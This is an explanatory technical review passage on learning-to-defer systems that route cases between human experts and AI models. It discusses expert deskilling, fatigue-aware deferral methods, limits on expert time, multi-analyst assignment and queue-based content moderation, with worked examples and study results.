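Suppose that on 100 of the hard films, all of one type, the expert gets 77 right and the model 75. An update raises the model to 78, so the operator retrains the policy and moves these films to the model, gaining one correct reading. After a year without practice, the expert would get only 70 right. Then the hospital replaces its scanner, and the model drops to 72. If the expert had kept in practice, the service could have sent the films back to her and got 77 right. Now it can get at most 72, five fewer, even though each routing decision was correct when the operator made it.

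The feedback loop can also improve the expert's skill. With the model handling routine films, she reads more hard ones per hour than before, so she may get better at them and widen her lead over the model. Whether the team gains overall depends on how far practice on one kind of film helps with another.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe such a loop mathematically. In their model, a person has skill $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the AI has fixed skill $\theta_a$, and a share $p$ of tasks goes to the AI. Skill and delegation change over time at the rates

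$$\dot\theta=\theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta)-\Delta\,p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\dot p=\kappa\,p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2-(1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

In the first equation, the term $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ represents learning. It grows with the share of tasks the person does herself and with how much she still has to learn. $\Delta\,p\,\theta$ represents forgetting, and $\Delta$ sets how fast it happens relative to learning. In the second equation, $(1-\theta)^2$ is the expected loss when the person does a task, and $(1-\theta_a)^2$ is the expected loss when the AI does it. When the person's loss is larger, the AI's share of tasks grows at a speed set by $\kappa$.

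If $p$ stays fixed, skill settles at a single level:

$$\theta^\infty=\frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

If $p$ responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. Either the person regains full skill and delegates nothing, or she delegates everything and loses the skill. The outcome depends on her starting point. With $\theta_a=0.5$ and $\Delta=2$, a person who starts exactly as skilled as the AI ends up fully skilled if she initially delegates less than one third of tasks, and loses the skill if she delegates more.

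Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a better AI leads to the low-skill outcome from more starting points. AI can raise performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than it would have been without AI.

That last result depends on the assumption that anyone will eventually become perfect with practice. If a radiologist's accuracy levels off below the model's, the team loses nothing by giving the model those films, as long as the model keeps working as well. Huang and Vishnoi present the equations as a guide to the kinds of outcome to expect, not as a calibrated description of people. They also assume a learner who decides for herself how much to delegate. A deferral policy that an operator retrains on measured accuracy follows similar logic, but it can reassign a whole kind of case at once.

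*SCAN* (2026), a conceptual framework for dividing tasks between people and generative AI, predicts a cycle instead. People delegate tasks once they are good at them, lose some skill through lack of practice, and then regain it by doing the tasks again with the AI's help. The predictions differ because *SCAN* assumes that skilled people delegate, whereas Huang and Vishnoi's model assumes that people delegate when the AI outperforms them. A deferral policy is closer to the second assumption because it gives the AI the cases where the expert is weaker, so an expert who falls behind does not automatically get those cases back to rebuild the skill.

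Policies that adapt to changing experts don't necessarily account for their own effect on the experts' skill. Mou and colleagues model an expert's accuracy as depending on time, not on which cases she has been reading. Their policy can respond to a decline in accuracy, but it can't represent the possibility that its own allocation of cases caused the decline.

### Keeping some cases for practice

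An operator has to decide whether the skill is still needed before paying for practice. Rosenbluth quotes the physician Robert Wachter, who notes that new technology has made many old skills obsolete without doing harm. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad argues that AI is different because its performance changes with the world around it, so it needs people who can supervise it.

The most direct remedy is to give the expert some of the cases the model would normally handle. Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation gives an idea of how many she would need.

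| Share of cases she practises on | Long-run skill, slow forgetting ($\Delta=0.1$) | Long-run skill, fast forgetting ($\Delta=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Experts who handle a modest share of cases keep most of their skill if they forget slowly, but even half the cases isn't enough if they forget quickly. An operator would have to measure how quickly its own staff forget, and the rate probably differs between kinds of case.

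van de Sande and colleagues recommend a version of this remedy for doctors who use AI: scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, along with separate audits of performance with and without it. No trial has compared different amounts of such practice, but the colonoscopy studies come close to testing it by accident. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI. If their decline was real deskilling, that much practice did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors worked in a centre where half the rooms had no AI, and their unaided detection held up.

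In the X-ray service, the expert could practise on routine films without adding any errors. The operator would let the model decide those films and have the expert read them without seeing its answer, so the practice would require only her time. She might read less carefully if nothing depended on her answer, though, which could make the practice less valuable.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "curriculum-aware task routing" for juniors, which would choose each person's cases partly by what they need to learn. It also suggests requiring experts to write down their reasons, or how their decision could prove wrong, so that they stay mentally engaged. Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing, or making people think a case through before they accept a suggestion. Neither work tests how these ideas affect professionals' later performance without AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced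 Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveys lung specialists about which remedies they favour, but doesn't show whether those remedies work.

Rosenbluth notes that pilots receive special training to keep up their skills despite the autopilot. A hospital could find out whether similar training works for its radiologists by randomly assigning them different amounts of practice on routine films, then testing all of them without AI several months later.

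## How does fatigue change the best deferral decision?

Skill fades over months, so occasional retraining can keep the policy up to date. Fatigue can lower an expert's accuracy within a morning and disappear by the next, so the policy would have to treat the same case differently at different times of day to account for it. This is worthwhile only if fatigue changes whether the expert or the model is the better choice for a case. The right adjustment also depends on whether the expert tires with time or with the number of cases read.

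### How much does accuracy change over a working day?

Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, compared 197 sessions in which radiologists read test sets of mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologist correctly clears, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 a.m., 71.70% between 10 a.m. and noon, 81.39% between 2 and 4 p.m. and 73.95% between 4 and 6 p.m. The radiologists' success at locating cancers did not change significantly.

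The two dips, one before lunch and one at the end of the day, could reflect fatigue or differences between radiologists. Each session seems to come from a different radiologist, so the study didn't follow anyone through a day. The figures would look the same if the late-morning readers had lower thresholds for suspicion.

Two studies of routine work also found that radiologists judged scans to be more suspicious later in the day. Bernstein and colleagues studied 97,671 mammograms read by 18 radiologists, according to The Hospitalist. Allegretto, in *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls*, reports that the odds of recalling a woman after a 3D mammogram rose by 7% with each additional hour, which would compound to about 70% over eight hours. The researchers link this increase to less experienced readers. The effect was much weaker in prostate MRI. Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in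 *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, analysed 35,004 readings and found that scores on a five-point scale of suspicion rose by 0.005 per hour, or 0.05 over ten hours.

The largest record of change across a whole week measures how much senior radiologists edited drafts by residents (trainee radiologists). RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting* describes how Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues in Basel compared 117,402 final reports with the residents' drafts. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 by the overlap in wording. Drafts from the end of a shift scored 16% lower than drafts from 8 a.m. Scores were lowest on Fridays and rose for a while after lunch. Senior radiologists may rewrite clumsy sentences as well as wrong diagnoses, so the 16% drop doesn't measure how many more errors residents made.

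Direct counts of errors give smaller changes. Specialists who re-read body CT scans from night shifts found clinically important errors in 2.5% of scans from the first half of a shift and 3.7% from the second half.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) uses 2.9 million screening readings by 148 radiologists in Norway to estimate how performance depends on a mammogram's position in a batch, meaning a run of readings without a break of 15 minutes or more. The estimates below are adjusted for weekday and time of day.

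| Position in the batch | Share of cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% |

If we treat the radiologists as a single reader, $d'$ is about 2.8 at both the 10th and the 150th position. They could tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before but had become more reluctant to call anything suspicious. Their median time per examination also dropped from 35 seconds to 23, but this explained only about 17% of the fall in cancers found. The study probably overstates the share of cancers caught at every position, because it counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader's suspicion led to its discovery.

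If a deferral policy counts all errors equally, it should send the radiologist more cases late in the session. Compared with 8,000 readings at the 10th position in a batch, 8,000 at the 150th would produce about one more missed cancer and about 90 fewer false alarms, so she would make fewer errors in total. An operator who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 90 false alarms would want to send her fewer late cases, and would have to build that preference into the loss.

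Some researchers found no effect. Backmann and colleagues describe a randomised trial that changed the order of the second reader's mammograms so that the two readers would reach the same films at different points in a batch. The change made no difference to cancer detection or recall. Huhtanen and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, found no significant effect of the day or the hour on how well radiologists read X-rays of bones and joints. A *Correction* to that paper adds that the residents made more errors on night shifts.

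The measured changes are therefore modest and vary in direction. Suspicion rose over the day in some studies and fell over the course of a batch in Norway. In the X-ray service, the expert leads the model by 13 points on hard films, so even an 11-point fall in her accuracy would not change the routing. On films where she leads by only a few points, ordinary afternoon fatigue could make her less accurate than the model.

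### An expert who tires only when she works

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) assumes that fatigue comes from the work itself. Its method, FALCON, keeps a count $n$ of the cases the expert has decided in the current session. The count rises by one when the policy defers a case and does not change when the model decides one. It resets to zero at the start of the next session to represent a night's sleep.

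Her accuracy depends on this count. It rises while she warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. For a session of 100 cases, the first of their three example curves is

$$w(n)=\begin{cases}0.9+0.1\,(n/5)^2 & \text{if } n\leq 5\\[4pt]0.7+\dfrac{0.3}{1+e^{\,0.1\,(n-37.5)}} & \text{if } n>5\end{cases}$$

She starts at 90%, peaks at 100% on the fifth case, then declines towards 70%. The decline is halfway complete at 37.5 cases, and the 0.1 in the exponent sets how steep it is.

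| Cases the expert has decided | 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her accuracy | 90% | 100% | 96% | 83% | 73% | 70% |

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on every case. If the expert decided all 100 cases, she would average 80.9%. A policy that compared only these averages would send her every case, because hers is slightly higher. But she is more accurate than the model for her first 44 cases and less accurate after that. If she decides 44 and the model decides the other 56, the team gets 85.3% right. Neither is better at any particular kind of case, so the whole gain comes from her stopping before fatigue makes her less accurate than the model.

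When cases differ, it also matters which ones use up her good hours. Deferring an easy case now makes her slightly worse on every case she gets later, so the policy has to weigh today's small gain against that cost. Zhang and colleagues express this as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard description of decisions that affect later ones. At each step the policy receives the image and the count $n$, and chooses the model or the expert. The reward $r_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $c_t=1$ for a deferred case and 0 otherwise, the aim over a session of $T$ cases is

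$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_l\;\leq\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\Big]\;\leq\;d_u$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $d_l$ and $d_u$ are the lowest and highest acceptable shares of deferred cases. (In training, the method also discounts later rewards slightly.) To get a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65%. If the policy defers more than 65% of cases during training, a penalty on deferral grows until the share comes back down. If it defers fewer than 55%, a second penalty pushes the share up.

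The policy was trained by trial and error on simulated sessions, each with a new, randomly drawn fatigue curve. It never receives the expert's particular curve or any record of whether her answers were right. It learns a response to the count that works reasonably well across the range of curves.

### FALCON's results at matched coverage

A policy can look more accurate just because it defers more often, so Zhang and colleagues compared methods at the same coverage, the share of cases the model decides. They report that FALCON was the most accurate at every coverage level on all four of their image collections. The table gives accuracy averaged over all coverage levels, from 0% (the expert decides everything) to 100% (the model decides everything).

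| Images | FALCON | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Emotions in photographs (Flickr10K) | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Collagen fibres under the microscope (MiceBone) | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON's advantage was larger when the expert tired more. In one test on the everyday objects, all methods trained on the fatigue pattern they would later face. With an expert who stayed above 80%, FALCON averaged 79.6 and the next-best method 78.8. With ordinary fatigue the scores were 76.9 and 73.1, and with rapid fatigue 72.4 and 67.4.

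All of these experts are simulated, and they tire far more than the radiologists in the field studies. In the main test on everyday objects, the expert's accuracy peaks between 80% and 100%, then falls toward a minimum between 40% and 50%. On colon tissue, the minimum is between 60% and 70%. The paper's section titled "Real-world Human Studies" uses data from real people, but its expert is also simulated. Zhang and colleagues took a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which performance fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to an expert classifying colon tissue. FALCON again did better than the other methods.

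These results are also hard to read as evidence about fatigue because the simulated expert is equally accurate on every type of image, and her accuracy changes only with the number of cases she has handled in a session. If two policies each send her 40 cases in a session, she gets the same number right on average, whichever cases they are and whenever they arrive. So at matched coverage, FALCON can't gain much by sparing a tired expert. Most of its advantage must come from the model's answers on the cases it keeps, either because FALCON chose those cases better or because some of the other methods trained their models differently. Sending her very uneven numbers of cases in different sessions would also lower her overall accuracy a little. FALCON's lead may grow with fatigue because the other methods have trouble learning from an erratic expert.

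A fatigue curve is most useful for deciding how many cases to defer, as in the 44-case example, but a comparison at matched coverage fixes that number. An operator who trusted the curve could get much of the benefit with a simple rule that ranks the session's cases by how likely the model is to be wrong and defers the most likely errors first, stopping when the expert's expected accuracy on the next case falls below the model's. Zhang and colleagues did not compare FALCON with a rule like this. The rule does require knowing the session's cases in advance, or at least roughly what they will be like, whereas FALCON decides each case as it arrives.

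The FALCON paper tests an ordinary deferral method with the same kind of session memory as FALCON, to see whether that memory explains FALCON's advantage. Adding the memory helped when the expert received few cases and hurt when she received many. FALCON was still more accurate at every coverage level.

### An expert who follows a timetable

Mou and colleagues instead model fatigue as depending on time. In their method, EDA-L2D (Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer), the deferral score can depend on a case's position $t$ in the session and on whether the expert's recent answers were right.

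The simpler version learns a separate deferral score for each position. It uses the loss of Mozannar and Sontag with a time index:

$$-\log q^t_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m_t=y]\,\log q^t_\perp(x)$$

As before, $q_y$ is the share the network puts on the true answer and $q_\perp$ is the share it puts on deferral. The images don't get harder during the day, so the network's scores for the possible answers are the same at every position, and only its score for deferral changes. If the expert is usually wrong at step 40, the second term seldom rewards deferral, and the policy learns to leave those cases to the model.

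The other version replaces the separate scores with a recurrent network, which carries memory from one case to the next. Its input includes whether the expert's last observed answer was right. In use, that information exists only for deferred cases, so the network keeps using the last result until the next deferral. When the policy stops deferring to a tired expert, it also stops getting evidence about whether she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to find out. This exploration matters even more when nobody knows the pattern of change beforehand.

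Their main test used everyday images and simulated experts. They modelled each expert's accuracy over time on one of three crowdworkers, whose real answers they also replayed. One worker's accuracy was nearly perfect until it collapsed late in the session, another's dipped briefly, and the third's declined towards the end. The table shows team accuracy over 50 steps.

| Policy | Late collapse | Brief lapse | Gradual fading |
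|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, no feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The recurrent network gained between 0.9 and 3.3 points over the ordinary policy. Nearly all of that gain came from access to the timetable. Withholding all results of the expert's answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points.

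The gains were about the same size when the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, which is the only test of either method that uses real people's decisions. But they built each worker's training curve from the same 200 answers they later replayed, so the policy had effectively learned in advance when that person would falter. The replay suggests that a simulated expert can stand in for a real one whose pattern is already known. It can't show whether a worker's performance would collapse at the same point on another day, and the method depends on such patterns repeating.

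### When the expert departs from the pattern

Feedback should be more useful when the expert behaves in a new way. To test this, Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated expert's accuracy by up to 15 points for five steps, without retraining the policy. During the deepest drop, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers, compared with 0.37, 0.03 and 0.05 without a drop. These gains are small, and the overall advantage over an ordinary policy shrank at the same time, from 2.15 points to 0.74 for the worker with the brief lapse.

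The version with a separate score for each step did at least as well as the recurrent network during these drops, even though it receives no feedback. For the same worker, it kept an advantage of 1.38 points. Feedback on the expert therefore did not make the recurrent network the more robust choice. When the session ran ten steps longer than in training, the network was sometimes worse than a policy that ignored time, by up to 1.6 points. The version with separate scores kept using its last score and stayed ahead of that policy in every condition.

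Feedback in a hospital would also be slower than in the experiment. When results reached the network only every ten steps, the benefit for the worker with the late collapse fell from 0.36 points to 0.15. Randomly reversing 30% of the results reduced it only to 0.27. The delay matters more because an old result describes someone who was less tired. If a radiologist learns weeks later whether a film showed cancer, that result can't provide this kind of feedback, but a colleague's second reading might.

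### Chest X-rays with amplified fatigue

For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the weekly pattern from the Basel study, so the shape of their fatigue curve comes from how heavily senior staff edited residents' drafts. To amplify the pattern enough to change the deferral decisions, they doubled each point's distance from the average, rescaled the curve to the range measured for real radiologists, and then multiplied the changes within each day by six. For a second curve, based on the emergency department, they multiplied these changes by three.

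They measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that the system gives a higher score to an X-ray with a certain finding than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 14 findings, the AUROC was 0.792 with an ordinary policy, 0.837 with separate scores for each step, and 0.836 with the recurrent network. On the emergency department's curve, the values were 0.774, 0.807, and 0.806, in the same order.

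The ordinary policy in this test was already trained separately for each weekday, so these gains come from following changes within a day. They were largest for findings on which the model was weak by itself, such as fractures, where the AUROC rose from 0.736 to 0.809. Deferring more of these findings when the simulated expert was nearly perfect could improve results a lot. Real radiologists probably reach that level less often, because the amplified curve peaks well above their measured accuracy.

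A third test used tweets, with accuracy curves that Mou and colleagues invented. The recurrent network gained 1.35 points with an expert who declined steadily and 0.88 with one who improved through practice. It gained 1.33 points with an expert who warmed up and then declined, in a pattern like the one Zhang and colleagues had proposed. In this version, however, the expert tired with every tweet that arrived, including those the model decided.

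### Tired by the hour or tired by the cases

Changing what drives the curve can change the best decision. For example, suppose a session has 100 films in the X-ray service's proportions: 70 routine films, on which the model is right 96% of the time, and 30 hard ones, on which it is right 75% of the time. The hard films are spread evenly through the session. The expert's accuracy follows the curve, rising from 90% to 100% and then falling to 70%, and is the same on both kinds of film.

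If she tires only from the films she reads, the best policy is to send her just the 30 hard ones. Her accuracy is still 90% when she reaches the last of them. If she instead tires as the session goes on, however few films she reads, she will be less accurate than the model on hard films after about the 53rd film of the session. The best policy is then for her to read even the routine films for a short period near the start, when her accuracy is above 96%, and to stop reading after the 53rd film.

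The table compares two rules under each kind of fatigue. It assumes that the policy always has her true current accuracy.

| Rule | Fatigue from films read | Fatigue from time passing |
|---|---|---|
| Send her all 30 hard films and no others | 95.8% | 91.5% |
| Send each film to whoever is more accurate at that moment | 94.9% | 92.2% |

The moment-by-moment rule is the time-indexed rule of Mou and colleagues. It is the best possible rule if deferral doesn't affect fatigue. But if deferral causes the fatigue, the rule sends her about ten routine films while she is freshest, though the model would have read them almost as well, and she is tired when she reads the later hard films. In this example it does worse than an ordinary policy that ignores fatigue and uses only her 81% average. That policy would send her exactly the 30 hard films, because 81% is above the model's 75% on hard films and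 below its 96% on routine ones.

Real experts probably tire in both ways. The Norwegian radiologists' thresholds changed with position in the batch even after adjusting for the time of day, which suggests that the reading itself had an effect. The Basel residents' drafts got better after lunch, which suggests that rest helped. FALCON can't represent this recovery because its count never falls during a session, so an expert back from lunch is modeled as being as tired as when she left. EDA-L2D could learn a recovery that always happens at the same time, but the effect of an irregular break could be detected only through feedback.

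Neither method accounts for some cases being more tiring than others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their count treats every case alike, and Mou and colleagues' simulated experts lose accuracy equally on easy and difficult images. Deferral sends experts mostly hard cases, so a fatigue curve measured on an ordinary mix could underestimate how quickly they tire.

An operator could find out which kind of fatigue its staff have without building either system. It could give each radiologist a light morning on some randomly chosen days and a full one on others, then compare her afternoon accuracy on similar films. If light mornings make no difference, a timetable is enough, and there is no benefit in giving her fewer cases earlier in the day. If light mornings improve her accuracy, the operator should limit how many cases she gets and send her the films on which the model is weakest. Mou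 and colleagues warn that such records could also be used to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for the deferral decision.

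## How should cases be assigned when experts have limited time?

An expert can read only a limited number of films in a day, even if she never tires. The optimal deferral rule does not account for this limit. Suppose the radiologist in the X-ray service can read only 150 of the 300 hard films. The rule still defers all 300, because she is more accurate than the model on every one.

This does harm in two ways. Each film she reads takes time from another, where she might have made more difference. Unread films also have to wait, and a patient with a collapsed lung can get worse in the meantime.

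### Ranking cases by the expert's lead

With $p(x)$ and $a(x)$ again as the expert's and the model's chances of being right, deferring a case gains $p(x)-a(x)$, her lead over the model. If the service defers a film where her lead is 5 points and leaves the model one where it is 20, swapping the two takes no extra time and gains 15 points. The best assignment leaves no such swap to make. The operator should therefore rank the films by her lead and defer from the top until her time runs out, which amounts to deferring when

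$$p(x)-a(x)>\tau$$

The cutoff $\tau$ is her lead on the last film she has time for, or zero if she has time for every film she reads better than the model. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that this kind of cutoff is optimal for any fixed model and any limit on the share of deferred cases. They compare expected losses instead of accuracies, so their result also covers errors that differ in severity.

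Ranking films by the model's uncertainty alone would waste the expert's time on films she finds almost as hard. If some films take longer than others, the operator should rank them by the expert's lead over the model per minute. Two films with 12-point leads that take two minutes each are a better use of her time than one with a 20-point lead that takes four.

### The price of expert time

Suppose again that the expert's lead varies evenly from 0 to 26 points across the 300 hard films. If she has time for only 150, she should read those where her lead is above 13 points. Her lead on these films averages 19.5 points, so the team would get 926 of the 1,000 films right, 29 more than the model alone. If she instead read the first 150 hard films to arrive, the team would get about 917 right. Ranking the films by her lead achieves three-quarters of the gain from reading all 300 in half the reading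 time.

The cutoff measures the benefit of having her read one more film. At 13 points, each extra film adds 0.13 correct answers on average, so she would have to read about eight more to avoid one error. The operator can compare this with the cost of overtime or a new hire. A penalty on deferral has the same effect as the cutoff, but any fixed penalty suits only one level of staffing.

| Films there is time to read | Best cutoff | Films right, best cutoff | Films right, cutoff left at 13 points |
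|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 19.5 points | 914 | 912 |
| 150 | 13 points | 926 | 926 |
| 225 | 6.5 points | 934 | 926 |
| 300 | 0 points | 936 | 926 |

The last column assumes that the model decides any deferred films the experts don't reach. In this example, about two fewer films are decided correctly if the cutoff isn't raised when staff leave, and seven to ten fewer if it isn't lowered when staff join, because the extra reading time then goes unused.

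A time limit also makes the policy more sensitive to who the expert is, because it now matters where she outperforms the model most, not only where she outperforms it. Suppose the old expert's accuracy was 20 points higher than the model's on 150 hard films of one type and 6 points higher on 150 of another, and her replacement has the opposite strengths. The replacement is still better than the model on both types, so with unlimited time the policy would not need to change. With time for only 150 films, the old policy sends her the type where her advantage is 6 points, which gains 9 correct readings instead of 30.

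Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied how to divide cases between doctors and an algorithm. They used photographs of the eye that several doctors had independently graded for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's about 4%. Dividing the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from using the time the algorithm saved so that more than one doctor could grade each remaining photograph. In the X-ray service, a department with time for 600 readings could similarly have two radiologists read each hard film. Raghu and colleagues combined grades that the doctors had already given, so the result doesn't show how doctors would perform under such a policy.

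### Many experts, each with a limit

Assigning each case in turn to the best available expert can use up the strongest expert's time on cases that others could handle almost as well. Suppose two fraud analysts have time for one case each. On the first case, analyst A is right 95% of the time and analyst B 94%. On the second, A is right 90% of the time and B 60%. Giving the first case to A leaves the second to B, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. The opposite assignment gives 1.84.

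Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, avoid this by assigning a whole batch of cases at once. Their method, DeCCaF, trains one model to predict the true answer and another to predict whether a given analyst will be right on a given case. The training records need only one analyst's decision per case. A solver then looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions:

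$$\max_{A}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\hat P(\text{correct}\mid x_i,j)\,A_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i A_{ij}=H_j,\quad \sum_j A_{ij}=1$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if decision-maker $j$ gets case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $H_j$ is the number of cases that $j$ takes from the batch. The limits enter only at this last step, so an operator can change them each morning without retraining anything, for example when an analyst is absent. Adding a new analyst is harder because the second model has no data on her decisions.

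DeCCaF also treats some errors as worse than others. In the main test setting, wrongly refusing a bank account counts 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudulent application, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 18 wrong refusals. During training, the method weights each case by how serious an error on it would be.

The test used synthetic bank-account applications based on real ones. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and the assignment methods divided these among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. The table shows the average weighted number of errors per 100 flagged applications, with a missed fraud counting as 1.

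| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a wrong refusal | Random assignment | Best available, case by case | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every row of the table, but in the first row it beat random assignment in only 56% of the 25 runs, too few to conclude that it was better there. The case-by-case method beat random assignment in only three of the six settings. It also used a separate model for each analyst, so we can't tell from the table how much of DeCCaF's advantage came from assigning the whole batch at once and how much from modeling the analysts jointly.

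The test also doesn't show how much extra expert time would help, because Alves and colleagues gave each analyst and the classifier about a tenth of the cases and varied these shares only modestly. In deployment, a classifier could take as many cases as the operator wanted.

### When the pool and the limits vary

The same research group had already varied the limits much more widely in *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a fraud dataset with decisions from 50 simulated analysts and a table of how many cases each can handle per batch. Its 300 scenarios differ in batch size, the share of cases the team could take, the number of absent analysts and the kind of analyst in the pool.

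They compared three ways of assigning flagged cases. One chose analysts at random. The other two used the same predictions of each analyst's errors, but one assigned cases one by one and the other planned the whole batch. The table gives the weighted number of errors for batches of 5,000 when the team could take half the cases and nobody was absent. The model alone made 918 weighted errors.

| Analysts in the pool | Random | Case by case | Whole batch |
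|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Strongly swayed by the model's score | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Reliant on few features of a case | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Biased against older customers | 712 | 712 | 682 |

Random assignment worked best in the mixed and standard pools. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to predict the analysts' errors well. Planning the batch helped most when the analysts followed simple patterns, presumably because their errors were easier to predict. When predictions are poor, a solver can optimise for noise. If staff have just changed, random assignment within each person's limit may be safer until the new people have a track record.

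More analyst time made little difference in the mixed pool. With random assignment, raising the team's share from 20% to 50% of cases reduced the score only from 752 to 750. The extra cases had low fraud scores, so additional analyst time probably already had almost no value. Analyst absence mattered only to the whole-batch method, and only when the team could take half the cases. In that setting, having half the analysts away raised the score from about 767 to 782.

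Both studies simulate analysts with formulas that flip the true answer with a probability based on the application's features and, for some analysts, the model's score. Neither formula includes time, so the simulated analysts don't tire, learn or react to the cases they receive, whereas real analysts might. The DeCCaF paper also warns that sending the hardest cases to a skilled analyst would make her record look worse than her colleagues'. It suggests giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide data for retraining.

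### When cases wait in a queue

A batch limit treats waiting as free until the end of the batch. In many services, cases arrive continuously and the delay itself does harm. A standard queueing formula shows how quickly it can grow. If films arrive at random at an average rate of $v$ per hour and the expert can read an average of $s$ per hour, with reading times that also vary at random, a film spends an average of

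$$\frac{1}{s-v}$$

hours waiting and being read. An expert who can read 20 films an hour takes 12 minutes to return a film if 15 arrive each hour, but a full hour if 19 do. Lowering the cutoff slightly can therefore delay every deferred case.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that checks AI-generated drafts and shows that AI can reduce the average human time per task while increasing the average wait. AI can let an overloaded team keep up with demand only if checking a draft, plus redoing work when errors slip through, takes less time than doing the task by hand.

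Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, build the queue into the deferral decision. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. In their model, the system makes three decisions in each period:

- whether to keep or remove a new post for now
- whether to add it to the queue for human review
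- which waiting post the reviewers should look at next

The provisional decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post, so a mistake keeps doing harm while the post waits. Let $r_k$ be the expected harm per period from the better provisional decision on posts of type $k$, and $\ell_k$ the number of periods for which people view such a post. Leaving the post to the model costs $r_k\ell_k$, while reviewing it after $d$ periods costs at most $r_kd$. Their rule, BACID, sends the post for review when

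$$\beta\,r_k\,\ell_k\;\geq\;Q_k$$

where $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting and $\beta$ is a constant. The queue length plays the part of the price $\tau$. If a reviewer leaves, the queue grows and the rule becomes more selective, without anyone having to forecast staffing. To choose the next post, the rule multiplies each type's queue length by how quickly reviewers can handle that type, and takes the oldest post from the type with the largest result.

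For example, suppose one post arrives per period, reviewers finish one every two periods on average, each post lasts 100 periods and $r_k=1$. Reviewing nothing gives a loss of 100 per post. Sending every post for review eventually gives the same loss if reviewers work in order of arrival, because once 50 posts are waiting, a new post reaches a reviewer only after people have stopped viewing it. With $\beta=0.1$, about 10 posts wait under the rule. Reviewers handle half the posts after a delay of about 20 periods, and the average loss falls to about 60. If reviewed posts didn't have to wait, it would be 50.

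Lykouris and Weng prove that the rule's average regret, its extra loss compared with an idealised benchmark in which reviews are immediate, grows with the square root of the longest post lifetime. The regret of a rule that reviews everything or nothing can grow in proportion to that lifetime. The proof allows arrivals and staffing to vary over time, but it assumes that reviewers are always right and that the operator knows how long posts last and how quickly reviewers handle each type.

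### Accepting the model's answer yields no feedback

These rules require an estimate of how often the model is wrong, and a system that makes this estimate during use has to rely on human reviews. Nobody checks the case when the system accepts the model's answer, so there is no evidence of whether that answer was right. Deferred cases provide this evidence only after a reviewer reaches them.

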